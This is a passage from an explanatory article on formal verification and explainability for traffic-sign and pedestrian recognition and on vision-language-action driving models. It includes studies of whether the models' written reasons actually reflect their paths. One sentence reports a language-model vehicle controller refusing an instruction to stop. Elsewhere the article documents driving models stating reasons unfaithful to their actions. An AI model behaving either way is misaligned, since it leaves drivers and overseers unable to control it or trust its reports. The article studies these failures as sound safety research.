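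The body parts are also less closely tied to the detections than the prototypes are. The prototype detector calculates the confidence of every box from the prototypes. In the concept network, a separate branch produces the boxes, and a simple rule then discards any box that contains no body part. This rule can remove false alarms but can't recover missed pedestrians. In the remaining boxes, the marked legs and head make the detection more plausible, but they aren't the reason for it. Feifel suggests that future networks assemble each pedestrian from the detected body parts, which would make the box depend on them.

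## Can an explanation be proved correct?

Feifel's cluster quality and the deletion test for heat maps both use a finite number of images, so an explanation that passes them may still fail on an untested image. A proof covers every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. D-RISE estimates the important regions of one image from a few thousand random masks. A proof could instead show that a network will label an image "stop" as long as certain pixels keep their values, however the other pixels change within a stated limit.

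### Checking infinitely many images

Programs called verifiers produce such proofs by calculating with ranges instead of single values. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness 6 and 3, and each may change by up to 1. The first pixel then lies between 5 and 7, and the second between 2 and 4. The network adds the two values to get $a$ and subtracts the second from the first to get $b$. The score for "stop" exceeds the score for the next-best class by $2a - 3b$, which is 9 for the original image.

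Over the whole set, $a$ is at least 7 and $b$ is at most 5, so the lead is at least 14 − 15 = −1. This doesn't rule out a change of label. However, $a$ reaches 7 only if the first pixel is 5, and $b$ reaches 5 only if that pixel is 7, so the worst case can't occur. The verifier therefore splits the range of the first pixel and tries again:

| First pixel | Lowest $a$ | Highest $b$ | Lead is at least |
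|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The lead is positive in both halves, so every image in the set has the label "stop".

Larger networks need many more splits. Most neurons replace negative values with zero, and the verifier may have to treat "zero" and "above zero" as separate cases for each of them. Thirty such neurons can produce about a billion combinations.

### Freeing one pixel at a time

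Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, used a verifier to build explanations. If $f(x)$ is the label of image $x$, a set of pixels $E$ explains it when

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } x'_i = x_i \ (i \in E) \ \text{ and } \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ (i \notin E)$$

The label must stay the same whenever the pixels in $E$ keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The set must also be minimal, meaning that freeing any one of its pixels would allow the label to change.

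To find such a set, the software goes through the pixels one at a time. An example with nine pixels works like this:

1. The software lets pixel 1 vary by up to $\varepsilon$ and fixes the other eight. The verifier proves that the label cannot change, so pixel 1 stays free.
2. Pixels 2 and 3 pass the same test, with all the pixels freed earlier varying at the same time.
3. With pixels 1 to 4 free, the verifier finds an image with a different label. The software fixes pixel 4 again and adds it to the explanation.
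4. Pixels 5 and 8 also fail the test, while 6, 7 and 9 pass.

The explanation consists of pixels 4, 5 and 8. Each failed test also produces an altered image with a different label, which shows an engineer what the network could have mistaken the sign for.

A minimal set is not always the smallest possible one, because the result depends on the order in which the software tests the pixels. Suppose the label changes only if pixels 1 and 4 vary together. Whichever of the two the software tests first is left out of the explanation, and the other is included. A pixel outside the explanation may therefore still matter to the network. VeriX measures how much the score drops when each pixel is set to zero, then tests the least influential pixels first. For traffic signs, this reduced the average explanation size from 383.5 pixels with a random order to 357.0.

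If the verifier cannot decide within 300 seconds, the method adds the pixel to the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

### Verified explanations of traffic signs

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on signs from GTSRB, the German benchmark, at 32 by 32 pixels. Their network distinguished only the ten most common classes, with 93.8% accuracy. The simple linear classifier in the original competition was more accurate, even though it had to distinguish all 43 classes. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5% of the brightness range. The table compares VeriX with LIME and Anchors, two post-hoc methods that give no proof.

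| Method | Average size, out of 1,024 pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 357.0 | 854 seconds |
| LIME | 452.9 | 8 seconds |
| Anchors | 557.7 | 26 seconds |

The verified explanations lay mostly on the signs, for example on the arrow of "keep right". For "road work" and "no passing", they included the white area around the dark symbols. These explanations, like heat maps, show only where the important pixels are.

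Wu and colleagues also pasted the pixels chosen by Anchors onto other images. After 1,000 such changes per image, only 15 of 100 explanations still produced the same label, against a guaranteed 100% for VeriX. The two figures are not comparable, because pasting replaces the rest of the picture completely, whereas the VeriX guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.5%, or about one level on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

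With such a small limit, a robust network would have an empty explanation, because the verifier could free every pixel. The average explanation has 357 pixels, which suggests that an invisible change spread over the picture can alter the label for many of these signs. This weakness may matter more to a safety engineer than the position of the pixels.

Newer methods are much faster. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which finds smaller explanations in less time, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by working on a simplified version of the network first. On one GTSRB network, *FAME* (2026) reports explanations of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for VeriX+, though FAME does not guarantee minimal explanations. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) achieves speed-ups of up to ten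 times on small networks but still describes scalability as a severe limit.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) points out that VeriX needs a separate query for every pixel. On the largest sign network that Wu and colleagues tried, each query took 8.5 seconds even with a faster, less exact verifier, and an explanation took almost two and a half hours. A CityPersons street image has 2.1 million pixels, so one explanation would take about 207 days at the same speed. A 25-fold speed-up would reduce this to about eight days, but queries on a full detector would probably take longer. Freeing blocks of pixels instead of single ones would need fewer queries, but the explanation would be coarser.

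### Which filters does the network need?

Verifiers can also check explanations of a network's internal structure. A *circuit* is a part of the network that performs a particular task. To test a candidate circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the network, for instance by setting its outputs to zero, and compare the circuit's result with the full network's.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan did this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) for a GTSRB network with 48 filters, each of which produces one feature map. For every group of three images of the same class, their software went through the filters one by one. It removed a filter if the remaining circuit's raw scores for the correct class stayed within 5.0 of the full network's.

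Ordinary, sampling-based discovery checks this agreement only on the three images. The provable version checks it on every image whose pixel values all lie within 0.001 of one of the three. To do this, the researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network that takes one image and outputs both sets of scores. The verifier then determines whether the two scores can differ by more than 5.0.

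| | Sampling-based | With proof |
|---|---|---|
| Average circuit size, out of 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Circuits that agree over the whole region | 27.6% | 100% |
| Time per circuit | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |

The 100% follows from the method, since the software removes a filter only after a proof. The result for the sampling-based circuits is more informative. Almost three-quarters of them matched the network on the three images but not on every image close to them. Avoiding this took less than one extra filter on average, but about 9,000 times as much computing time.

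Some of these failures may be slight, since a circuit fails if its score is off by 4.9 on the original image and by 5.1 on a neighbouring one. In a test on handwritten digits, 19% of sampling-based circuits stayed within the permitted score difference. When the correct class instead had to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% passed.

A circuit that passes the GTSRB test can also label a sign differently from the network. If the network scores "stop" at 12 and "no entry" at 9, a circuit that scores them at 8 and 9 is within the limit but labels the sign "no entry". The region is also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the region contains no other image that an ordinary 8-bit camera could store.

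Setting the removed filters to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because they might never produce zeros in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore also required circuits to agree with the network when the removed filters take any values they could produce for images in a given region. Only 38% of the circuits found by setting filters to zero met this condition, as did 40.5% of those found by setting them to average values. Circuits with a proof kept 34.3 filters on average and took 48 minutes each.

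Such a circuit shows which filters the network does not need on three images, but not what the remaining 30 or so filters respond to. Someone would still have to interpret those, perhaps with concept probes.

### How far verification reaches

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measure of what verifiers can handle, the results of an annual competition. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which Hadad and colleagues also used.

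| Network | Image size in pixels | Properties | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | 52 × 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Most weights in the sign classifiers are +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy. The tools had to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. No tool proved this for any image. They did produce 36 refutations, which are useful because each includes an altered image that the network misclassifies.

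VGG16 has 138 million parameters, so a network's size alone does not rule out a proof. But some of the 18 properties for VGG16 allowed only one pixel to change, which makes a proof much easier.

The reduced YOLO is the closest of the three to a pedestrian detector. Its main feature extractor is much smaller than the original's. The property requires that at least one box still detect the same object with sufficient confidence. It applies to the network's raw outputs, before non-maximum suppression, which could still remove that box. A CityPersons image has 776 times as many pixels as the detector's input image. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall, the usual minimum in benchmarks, would almost fill the height of that input.

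Other work on detectors has similar limits. *VerifIoU* (2024) proves that a single box around a runway stays stable under small changes, and leaves YOLO and non-maximum suppression to future work. *LipSSD* (2026) cites a later runway detector verified on crops of 128 by 128 pixels, and concludes that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detection models and datasets. It also describes median smoothing, an alternative that guarantees boxes and classes by running the detector on many noisy copies of an image. One detection took 2,000 runs, so processing 25 frames per second would require 50,000 runs per second.

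Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The competition included networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday things. One network classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label if pixels changed by up to two brightness levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

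Verifiers also contain errors. Ladner and colleagues found that NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A long-term goal of the competition is for tools to output proofs that another program can check. Until then, a manufacturer that relies on a verifier in its safety case also needs evidence that the verifier is correct.

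These limits may change quickly. The second-place tool, vibecheck, scored within 3% of the winner, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

### Rain, glare and camera movement

Even a proof for a full-size detector would cover only the set of images that engineers specify. Most of the sets described here allow only slight changes in each pixel's brightness. The overexposed yellow diamond in GTSRB had changed by far more than 0.5%. Dirt and raindrops can replace whole groups of pixels. If the camera moves so that a sign shifts by one pixel, some pixels at its edges may turn from black to white, although the picture looks almost the same. An image of a pedestrian the car has never encountered will also differ from every recorded image by more than 0.5%.

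Researchers can instead define the set by what causes the change. In one competition benchmark, a camera moves slightly in an indoor scene. The best tools proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted 6, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.

Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the classifier on everything this network can produce within a given range. Several tools settled all 72 properties, proving 64 and refuting 8. Ladner and colleagues' report describes such real-world changes as less studied than fixed limits on pixel values. Engineers could try the same approach with a generator that adds rain to street images. The proof would cover only the rain that the generator can produce, so engineers would have to show through testing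 that real rain looks similar in camera images.

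## Do driving models that give reasons in words make recognition easier to check?

Heat maps, probes, prototypes and proofs all explain an output such as "pedestrian" or "stop". Some newer driving models turn camera images directly into a path for the vehicle, without producing such an output. Some of them also write a sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian at the crossing". Researchers call a model that combines images, text and driving in this way a *vision-language-action model* (VLA).

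### Testing recognition without a detector

A model that outputs only a path produces no boxes to compare with those of human annotators, so researchers usually score it by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. Suppose the car ahead brakes for someone on a crossing. A model that brakes only because of the car ahead gets a perfect score, but without a car ahead it might not brake for the pedestrian at all.

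Engineers can check whether a model's written reason mentions a pedestrian, but they can't count every omission as a miss. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model trained to name only the factors behind a driving decision, so its reason may be correct even if it leaves out someone on the pavement. Engineers could calculate a miss rate only for scenes in which the car has to change how it drives because of a pedestrian.

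### How the model produces a reason

Alpamayo-R1 works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of tokens, which are small packets of numbers. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. A language model processes these tokens together with the car's recent motion and writes the reason piece by piece.
3. A separate network, the action expert, calculates a path of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps.

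The action expert receives the language model's internal values for the images as well as for the reason. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write this kind of model as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

where $o$ stands for the images and motion, $z$ for the reason and $a$ for the path. Because the last factor contains $o$, the path can depend on the images directly and ignore the reason.

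NVIDIA's data cover 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries and include 700,000 video segments with written reasons. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the reasons, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. The labeller picks the driver's decision from a fixed list, such as "yield", and names causes visible in the two seconds before it. The labeller also sees the six seconds after the decision, to help identify it. The labels are therefore an observer's explanation of a human driver's decision. A vision-language-action model (VLA) trained to imitate these labels writes what an observer would probably write, which may differ from what the model's own path depends on.

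A final training stage rewards the model for giving good reasons, planning good paths and making the two agree. A simple program checks whether the stated manoeuvre matches the path, and NVIDIA reports that this stage improved agreement by 37%. The program doesn't check the stated cause of the manoeuvre, so if the car slows down, "slowing for a pedestrian" and "slowing for a red light" both pass.

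### Which models are on the road?

NVIDIA has driven Alpamayo-R1 on city streets, with a delay of 99 milliseconds per run. Zurvas reports in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (2026) that the two companies extended their partnership in October 2026 to future cars with Alpamayo software. Mercedes-Benz is launching its MB.Drive Assist Pro driver-assistance system in selected Californian cities in December, according to Walford's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026).

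The Chinese carmaker XPENG has tested its second-generation VLA on roads in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July 2026. The company plans to begin global deliveries in the first half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026), a Chinese news report. AutoVLA and ORION, two other models in the tests below, come from research groups.

Computing power limits all of these models. Sia (2026) reports in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that an ordinary vision-language model needs several seconds per run on the chip in some XPENG cars, so the company built a leaner version. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses the same problem. A carmaker that installs a smaller model than the one researchers tested has to test the reasons again. A car with a "vision-language-action" model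 also doesn't necessarily write out its reasons or store them.

### For and against reasons in words

Anyone can read the reasons a driving model writes. An engineer can search thousands of drives for the word "pedestrian", a passenger can understand why the car is braking, and an investigator can look up what the model wrote before a crash. Writing reasons also seems to improve the driving. In difficult scenes, a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained with reasons had an error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained on paths alone, measured on the best of six proposed paths.

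A model can give a fluent reason that fits the scene while relying on something else. Foutter and colleagues distinguish between faithful reasoning, which reflects what the model relies on, and *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving. The lower error is evidence only that the reasoning is functional.

Language models also bring new problems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models that turn spoken commands into vehicle control. Some took many seconds to respond, and one refused an instruction to stop. Feakins and colleagues could not complete a safety argument under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, partly because a carmaker has no control over how such a model was trained.

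Two experiments can help settle whether a reason is faithful. In the first, engineers keep the images and change the reason, for instance from "stop for the pedestrian" to "the road is clear". If the car's path stays the same, it does not depend on the words. In the second, they remove only the pedestrian from the images. If the car no longer slows down and the reason no longer mentions a pedestrian, the pedestrian affected both.

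The second experiment matters more for checking recognition, because a reason could correctly report what the path depends on without influencing the path, just as a speedometer can be right without driving the car. Both experiments need a control, because these models use random numbers and their paths can change when nothing relevant has changed.

### "Lost in Fog"

In *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) disturbed the whole image and recorded whether the model's stated reason and its path changed together. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first undisturbed and then with eight artificial disturbances, each applied to all cameras at once. The disturbances included two fog levels, corresponding to visibility of about 500 and 100 metres.

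The table shows how often the wording of the reason changed and how often the path moved by more than 5 metres on the paper's scale. The last column gives the share of those large path changes in which the wording also changed, and so could have served as an alarm.

| Disturbance | Reason changed | Large path change | Increase in ADE | Caught by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.01 m | 78.7% |
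| Noise, strength 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.07 m | 60.1% |
| Noise, strength 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.15 m | 62.4% |
| Noise, strength 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.30 m | 63.3% |
| Darker (40% brightness) | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.05 m | 63.5% |
| Brighter (160%) | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.06 m | 72.8% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.06 m | 76.5% |
| Dense fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.09 m | 60.0% |

The reason changed in 5,443 of the 15,968 disturbed runs, or 34%. Nearly all of these changes affected an action or an object, not just the phrasing. In one example, the model's original reason for keeping its distance was a car directly ahead. With noise, its output stated that nothing needed attention.

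The average path deviation was 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures are larger than the typical shift in the path because the paper's formula adds up the squared distances at all 64 points and takes the square root. A path that is 1 metre off at every point therefore scores 8 metres, so 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to about 0.5. The 5-metre threshold, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe as enough to leave several lanes at motorway speed, corresponds to about 0.6 metres, which a slight difference in speed could produce.

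The scale does not affect the ratio between the two groups, which is 5.3 to 1. But the correlation across individual runs is a moderate 0.53, so a changed reason accounts for about 28% of the variation in path deviation. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99, but this is between averages for the eight disturbances and mainly shows that stronger disturbances change both outputs more.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the path may not depend on the reason, because the same damaged image features could alter both. Chance could also contribute to the changes in the path. They used the same random seed in every run, but a reason of a different length may use up more or fewer random numbers before the path calculation begins, so the path would start from different numbers regardless of the reason's content. Rerunning the undisturbed clips with different seeds would show how large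 this effect is. A chance effect would fit the small loss of accuracy, since even the strongest noise raised the ADE only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

Using a changed reason as an alarm caught 65% of the large path changes overall and gave an alarm in 10% of the other runs. A moving car couldn't use this alarm as tested, because it has no undisturbed image for comparison. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the reasons for consecutive frames instead. The wording of a single reason doesn't help, because the model's statements that the lane was clear were worded just as confidently when the images were noisy.

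Suppressing the model's reason raised its average error from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. This shows that producing text helps the model, but not that the meaning of the text matters.

### Changing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues carried out the first of the two experiments in October 2026 (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). They edited the reasons that four models gave and recalculated the paths from the same images. As a control, they reworded each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the rewording.

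The table shows the average change in the path, in metres. "Rewritten" means a language model changed the stated decision, for example from left to right. "Negated" means a fixed template contradicted it. The last column shows the effect of blanking the cameras, for comparison.

| Model and test data | Reason deleted | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
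| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Deleting the reason, or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length, affected AutoVLA and ORION more than contradicting it did, so these models depend mainly on the presence or form of the text. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained further with rewards, responds to the meaning. Even so, rewriting its decision moved the end of the path by only 2.1 metres on average. By comparison, a car that continued at 50 km/h would be more than 50 metres further along after 6.4 seconds than one that braked gently to a stop. However, many of the edited decisions were small sideways movements, for which a small change is correct.

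Manalu and colleagues also compared the stated direction with the unedited path. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. This measure may underrate Alpamayo because NVIDIA defines a "nudge" in its labels as a temporary movement to one side. A car that moved left around a parked truck and then returned could end up on either side.

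AutoVLA's reasons usually match its paths, but contradicting a reason barely changes the path. A match is therefore not enough to show that the path depends on the reason. Both may follow from something else, such as the driving instruction the model receives.

### Removing the pedestrian

In the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had named as its reason. AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models then stopped mentioning the object. This suggests that the words depend on the images, which is encouraging for recognition. The new path did not always match the new reason, but the paper does not report how often this happened.

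In *What Do They See?* (July 2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues examined only the path planned by Alpamayo 1. They removed one object at a time from 210 street scenes in Boston and Singapore and measured how far the path moved. Removing a person moved it by 0.46 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48 and a car by 0.35. A person was the most influential object in 48 scenes and a traffic light in 41. There were only eight stop signs, too few to judge their influence.

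The averages look sensible, but the results for single objects do not. In some scenes, a pedestrian who had already crossed had more influence than one stepping into the car's path, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random numbers, only 40% of the top three objects stayed in the top three, so much of the ranking may be due to chance. The model also received a single still image from one camera, although it normally uses several cameras and a short history.

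A small effect is ambiguous too. If removing a pedestrian does not change the path, the model may have missed the pedestrian, or it may have detected them but treated them as irrelevant. A detector's output would show which of these happened.

### Adding a hazard

Foutter and colleagues did the reverse and added hazards, such as a falling cyclist or an oncoming car in the wrong lane, to 66 German street scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's written reason was an appropriate response in 16.9% of cases, and its path was in 15.4%. Both were appropriate, and for the same cause, in only 4.6%. In one scene, the written reason was to yield to the cyclist, but the model steered without slowing down.

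They also trained their own planner with a second model, called Pinocchio, that checks each step from the image to the reason and from the reason to the path. On ordinary German drives, 61.4% of the planner's outputs were fully consistent, against 43.4% for a version trained only to reduce path error. With the added hazards, the planner's reason and path responded together in 7.6% of cases. That is 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but the difference is only two scenes (five against three). The hazards were computer-generated, which may have made them harder to recognise. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a model can pass every consistency check and still calculate its path without using the reason.

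### Reasons from a fixed list

A model can also choose its reasons from a list, which makes them easier to count. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes a dashboard-camera image and chooses from four actions and 21 reasons, including "Obstacle: person/pedestrian" and "Traffic sign". The paper's Joint F1 score counts an output as correct only when both the action and the reason are correct. If the network outputs "stop" because of a traffic light when the true reason is a pedestrian, a score for actions alone counts the output as correct, but Joint F1 does not.

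With such a list, engineers can calculate how often the network leaves out "pedestrian" in scenes where annotators gave that reason for stopping. This restores part of what they lost with the separate detector. But the network calculates the action first and then uses it, together with the image features, to calculate the reason, so changing the reason could never change the action. To find out whether the pedestrian affected the decision to stop, engineers would still have to remove the pedestrian from the image and run the network again.

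## Which explanations count as evidence before release and after a crash?

Engineers can count the reasons a network outputs from a list, and they can edit a pedestrian out of an image to test whether that person affected the decision. Whether either result belongs in a safety case depends on what the engineers need to show. Before release, they need to find circumstances that could make the vehicle dangerous, while after a crash they need to find out what went wrong.

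In *Output Type Before Quality* (June 2026), Priyadershi and three colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a way to match explanation methods to such tasks. They compared six methods: Grad-CAM, SHAP, counterfactual explanations, the written reasons of vision-language-action models, and two causal methods (structural causal models and causal tracing).

### Rankings, what-ifs and causal diagrams

SHAP divides an output among the features of the input. It calculates how much the output changes when a feature is added, and averages this over every order in which the features could be added. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and there are $n$ features in total, feature $i$ receives

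$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose a detector's confidence in a pedestrian is 0.1 when the head and legs are both hidden, 0.3 when only the head is visible, 0.5 when only the legs are visible, and 0.9 when both are. Revealing the legs first raises the confidence by 0.4, and revealing them after the head raises it by 0.6, so the legs are credited with the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives the head 0.3, and the two credits add up to the whole rise of 0.8. The legs therefore rank above the head.

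A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. An example is "The detector would have found the road worker if the worker had not been wearing reflective strips."

A structural causal model is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for each effect. Engineers can use it to calculate what would happen if they set one variable themselves. Suppose it rains on 20% of drives, the wipers run only in the rain, and a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in rain and 2% in dry weather. The recorded miss rate is then 10% with the wipers on and 2% with them off. But if the wipers have no effect on the camera, switching them on for every drive would give a miss rate of

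$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%$$

and so would leaving them off. A causal model with arrows from rain to the wipers and from rain to the misses gives this answer. SHAP, applied to a model trained on the same records, could rank the wipers highly because they predict misses just as well as the rain does.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these two quantities *association* (what tends to occur together) and *intervention* (what happens when someone changes something). In this example, rain is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither affects the other.

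### Nineteen criteria

Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a University of York guide to safety cases for machine learning. They assigned the criteria to seven stages of a system's life. Under the four criteria for hazard identification, an explanation must contain a directed chain from an input condition to hazardous behaviour, give the size of the effect, control for confounders, and list the triggering conditions. Under the four for incident investigation, it must locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known, and help engineers update the safety case.

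Each method gets 2 points for a criterion if its type of output can satisfy it, 1 if it can do so partly, and 0 if it cannot. SHAP gets 0 for the directed chain because it produces a ranked list, which contains no arrows, however accurate it is. A counterfactual explanation gets 1 because it implies one path at a time, and a structural causal model gets 2 because it consists of arrows.

For each stage with $C$ criteria, they compared the best causal method with the best of the other four:

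$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best other score}}{2C}$$

In hazard identification, the structural causal model scores 8 out of 8, and the next-best method, counterfactual explanations, scores 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%, which exceeds the 30% minimum at which Priyadershi and colleagues consider a causal method necessary.

| Stage | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | Causal method necessary (gap 62.5%) |
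| Safety requirements | 2 | Causal and other methods tie |
| Data management | 3 | Causal method necessary (gap 50%) |
| Model development | 1 | Written reasons score highest |
| Verification | 2 | Causal and other methods tie |
| Monitoring on the road | 3 | Structural causal models and written reasons tie at 4 out of 6 |
| Incident investigation | 4 | Causal method necessary (gap 50%) |

Across all 19 criteria, structural causal models score 35 of 38 points and Grad-CAM scores 7. SHAP, the most common method in the papers that Kuznietsov and colleagues surveyed, scores 14. Priyadershi and colleagues found no use of structural causal models or causal tracing in that survey or another they consulted. If their criteria are right, researchers have mostly studied methods that cannot supply the evidence needed to identify hazards or investigate crashes.

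### How far the scores can be trusted

The paper acknowledges that the scores reflect only the type of output. A causal diagram with every arrow reversed would still receive the maximum score because it contains a directed chain.

The result also depends on what the standards mean by "cause". Priyadershi and colleagues interpret it as intervention in Pearl's sense, and note that other interpretations would favour causal methods less. An assessor might instead accept a well-argued account supported by tests. Five of the 19 criteria formalise what the researchers think a clause implies. Two of those five are among the three criteria for data management, so the verdict on data management is the weakest.

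The researchers scored the methods themselves. They tested the result by changing one score at a time by one point. All three verdicts held, and the smallest remaining gap was 33%. However, this test does not cover a different reading of "cause", which would change several scores at once. The researchers plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters dispute.

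### A pilot on 1,996 clips

Priyadershi and colleagues then tried three of the methods on one of NVIDIA's vision-language-action systems to check whether each produced the type of output expected from the scoring. They used 1,996 recorded driving clips, each in its original form and with 39 artificial disturbances of seven types. All three methods produced the expected type of output, but the content was less reliable.

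To build the causal model, software drew an arrow wherever a statistical test found a dependence. At the strict significance level of 0.01, it drew arrows from brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned path in all ten random splits of the data. It drew none from fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor, though fog appeared at the more usual level of 0.05. But a simple comparison of the paths with and without each disturbance showed an effect for all seven types. The missing arrows therefore reflect a weak test rather than harmless disturbances, and an engineer who trusted the diagram would have wrongly ruled out rain as a triggering condition.

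The paper treats the simple comparison as correlational evidence, which seems to understate its strength. The researchers imposed the disturbances themselves, on the same clips, so no confounder such as the time of day can explain the difference. The comparison is therefore an experiment that directly answers Pearl's question about intervention. Engineers who can rerun a network with one thing changed may not need to learn a causal diagram for that purpose. A diagram would be more useful for road recordings, where nobody controls the conditions, but its arrows are also harder to check there.

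The results for incident investigation were worse. The researchers tested whether software could learn to identify the disturbance from its effects alone, as an investigator might have to after a crash. It was right in 30.4% of cases, slightly below the 30.8% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

All three methods failed on one clip, in which the car approached a stop signal at low speed. Brighter images changed the car's path considerably, but the written reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the possible influences, and the causal model's learned signal pointed to a symptom instead of the cause.

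Across similar failures, in which the path shifted but the written reason stayed the same, SHAP ranked the responsible disturbance among its top five in 52.9% of cases. This is weak evidence, because SHAP was applied to a separate model that accounted for only 12% of the variation in the path. But a ranking that includes the cause about half the time can still help an engineer decide what to test first. Priyadershi and colleagues accept this use, as long as the ranking is not the main evidence of cause in the safety case.

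### What certification experts expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explanation methods, certification or both. The researchers found them through their own networks, and all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The questions covered AI in general, not only vehicles.

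The interviewees had successfully used explanations during development to find errors and biases and to check whether a model's behaviour was plausible. They expected explanations to be much less useful in certification. Some thought explanations would play only a minor role because they are not robust or complete enough. Others wanted to include them because they help find defects, but only as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and other methods. Almost all doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies.

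The experts also had trouble choosing a method. Many people use SHAP because it is free and easy to apply, but the experts doubted its reliability. Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, and then nobody knows which one is right.

Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. Dishonest manufacturers could always falsify test reports, but an explanation can be wrong even when everybody is honest. For instance, Guided Backpropagation can produce convincing heat maps even for a network with random weights.

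Fresz and colleagues conclude that either the manufacturer must guarantee that its explanations are correct, which they consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier must examine how the manufacturer produced them. For a heat map, the certifier would need to ask for the results of randomisation and deletion tests on the network used in the car. Few certifiers today are likely to have the expertise to judge those results.

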